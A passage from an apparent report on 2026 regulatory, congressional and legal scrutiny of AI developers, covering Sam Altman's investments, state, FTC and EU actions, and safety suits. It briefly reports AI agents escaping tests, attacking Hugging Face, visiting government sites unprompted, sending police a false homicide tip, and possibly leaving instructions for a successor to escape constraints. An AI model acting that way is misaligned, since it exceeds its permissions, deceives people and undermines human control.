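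Suppose the chief executive of Quarry AI, the invented company from earlier, owns no Quarry stock but owns 20% of a $1 billion power company. Quarry invests in the power company at a price that doubles its value. She gains $200 million on paper. If Quarry paid too much, its shareholders bear the loss and she bears none of it.

Republican attorneys general made this argument to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in May. They wrote that Altman's finances had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's results, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a reprint of the *Journal*'s report. They asked the SEC to review the conflicts before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The Hindustan Times story lists six states, while Bloomberg Government counted ten signatories.

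The same week, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into whether executives use charitable money to raise the value of companies they partly own. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Comer had demanded Altman's testimony by May 22. The Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) described a milder request for documents and for a briefing from the official who oversees conflicts of interest.

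Those documents include the records of an audit committee that OpenAI's board set up to examine conflicts involving Altman and other officers. OpenAI has never disclosed the committee's findings. If the findings clear Altman, publishing them would be the easiest way for the company to answer its critics.

OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, testified at the trial that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his investments, and the *Journal* reported that Altman had withdrawn from recent discussions about Helion. Disclosure and recusal are the right procedure, and they make a deal easier to defend in court. But Altman still runs the company, and the employees who decide how much power and which chips it needs know what he owns.

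Politics may have influenced Comer's decision to write to Altman. Comer had supported Musk's work on cutting the federal government, and he sent the letter in the middle of Musk's trial. That is a reason to question the timing, but the facts about Altman's stakes come from newspaper reporting and testimony and don't depend on Comer's motives.

Giving Altman a large stake in OpenAI would answer the attorneys general's complaint, but with billions of dollars of its stock, he would gain more from releasing a profitable model early. Someone who worries about the mission should prefer that he sell his outside investments.

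### Consumer and safety cases

The inquiries into Altman's investments concern how OpenAI is run. Musk's remaining case partly concerns this too, because it challenges the terms on which Microsoft funded the company. The other actions concern what the developers' products have done to users or might do to everyone.

| Action | Legal basis | What it could lead to | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
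| **Governance and funding** | | | |
| House Oversight inquiry | Congress's power to investigate | New laws on conflicts of interest | Requested documents by May 22 |
| Attorneys general's letter to the SEC | Securities disclosure rules | Fuller disclosure before OpenAI lists | Request sent in May |
| Musk's remaining claims | Antitrust and false-advertising law | Damages and court orders | Mediator appointed in July |
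| **Safety and consumers** | | | |
| 42 states' investigation of OpenAI | Probably state consumer-protection laws | A lawsuit or settlement | New York subpoena in June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | A binding order | Demands for documents in October |
| Eight states' suit against OpenAI | State consumer-protection laws | Court orders and penalties | Filed in October |
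| Public Citizen and others against five developers | California's unfair-competition law | A halt to the most advanced development | Filed November 12 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Public nuisance and unfair-competition law | Court orders and civil penalties | Filed November 16 |
| European Commission investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | The EU's AI Act | Fines and limits on sales | Planned for as early as December |

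The 42 states are investigating how OpenAI treats its users. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that New York subpoenaed records on advertising, health data, minors, older people and the methods OpenAI uses to keep people engaged. OpenAI said it took the concerns "seriously" and would cooperate.

The FTC's inquiry covers the developers' agents as well as their privacy practices. OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had unexpectedly visited several US government websites, including the SEC's. It said the models had read only public information and compromised nothing, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

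The FTC's demands compel testimony to the FTC, so CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* seems mistaken in suggesting that the agency could make the companies testify before Congress. A company that breaks the FTC's main statute for the first time usually has to accept an order about its future conduct and pays a fine only if it violates the order. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House task force that seems more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulating it.

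Consumer law can still hold a company to its purpose indirectly. A developer doesn't have to promise that it will test its models carefully, but if it tells customers that it does and then doesn't, it may have deceived them. The FTC has asked for both marketing materials and safety records, which it would compare to build such a case. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

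In its suit, California similarly alleges that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this testing led to the Hugging Face attack. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. His office also said OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about other incidents, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI had already said it was isolating its tests better and spending more on catching misbehavior.

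The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on what the court counts as a violation. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If the court counted only the 80 or so times the state says OpenAI lost control of its agents, the maximum would be about $200,000. If it counted each of a million misled Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An order that let the court supervise how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either sum.

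Public Citizen, a consumer group, and its fellow plaintiffs want much more. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in November. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs can use California's unfair-competition law only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it spent resources responding to the conduct it is suing over, so the suit may survive. But judges will hesitate to halt this development at the request of a few nonprofits when Congress has not done so.

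The suit quotes company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, which puts the most candid executives in an awkward position. Zuckerberg has given the plaintiffs less to quote because he has played down the danger, though he has not been more careful.

European officials have the clearest powers. Since August 2026 the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the companies' latest revenue rates, the maximum would be about $2 billion for Anthropic and $1.5 billion for OpenAI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers say the act's research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped, which could give the developers a defense.

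### Why the scrutiny came in 2026

The House inquiry and the letter to the SEC came two months before the Hugging Face attack, so runaway agents can't explain them. They followed the *Journal*'s article and coincided with Musk's trial. The attorneys general also said they were acting then because OpenAI was about to sell shares that index funds would have to buy.

The 42-state investigation became public on June 11, three days after OpenAI filed confidentially for its listing. Attorneys general can't organize 42 offices in three days, so they must have begun before the filing, and their questions suggest they are worried about children and personal data. The planned listing may have encouraged them, since a company preparing a prospectus has a strong reason to settle.

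After July, the incidents became the main driver of official scrutiny. The FTC opened its inquiry during the summer. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Bonta sent a subpoena in September. These actions also depended on disclosure, because officials learned about many of the incidents from the companies themselves. A developer that hid its failures might have attracted less attention, at least for a while.

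Insiders' warnings came later and seem to have added pressure to cases that had already started. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, after the FTC had been investigating for months. By late October, twenty House Democrats had written to Altman about safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, asking him to protect whistleblowers and continue a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They are in the minority and can't force him to answer.

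Public opinion gave officials another reason to act. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many attorneys general were also up for election in November 2026, though California sued two weeks after the vote.

Going public doesn't attract this much attention by itself. SpaceX listed in June with one man in control, but only one action in the table, Public Citizen's, targets it. OpenAI hasn't listed yet but faces most of the cases. It began as a charity, its chief executive has outside investments, and it had the most serious incident.

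### Concessions, disclosures and findings

The largest change to a developer's structure came in 2025, when Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, got OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control and accept conditions on safety. They had leverage without going to trial because a lawsuit from either of them could have delayed the recapitalization past SoftBank's deadline.

Musk spent far longer in court and won no concession, but the public learned about Brockman's notes, Microsoft's profit caps and the 2022 plan. Future plaintiffs can use these disclosures, although private plaintiffs may also be too late.

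Officials' influence on OpenAI's safety measures is harder to judge. The company paused training within weeks of the July attack, before Bonta's subpoena and the FTC's formal demands. It may have expected them, but the embarrassment of having attacked another company was probably enough reason to pause.

None of these actions has produced a finding that a developer broke the law. The FTC has not said whether it found any violation, and the suits filed in October and November have barely begun. A settlement could come sooner than a judgment. Meta's agreement in August to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety shows that general law can lead to large payments even from a company that never promised to put humanity first. But Meta's founder still controls the company, which shows the limits of this approach.

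OpenAI will next depend on a regulator when it tries to go public. The SEC's staff can delay the share sale until OpenAI fully answers their questions about Altman's investments, though the agency can't make the company protect its mission better.
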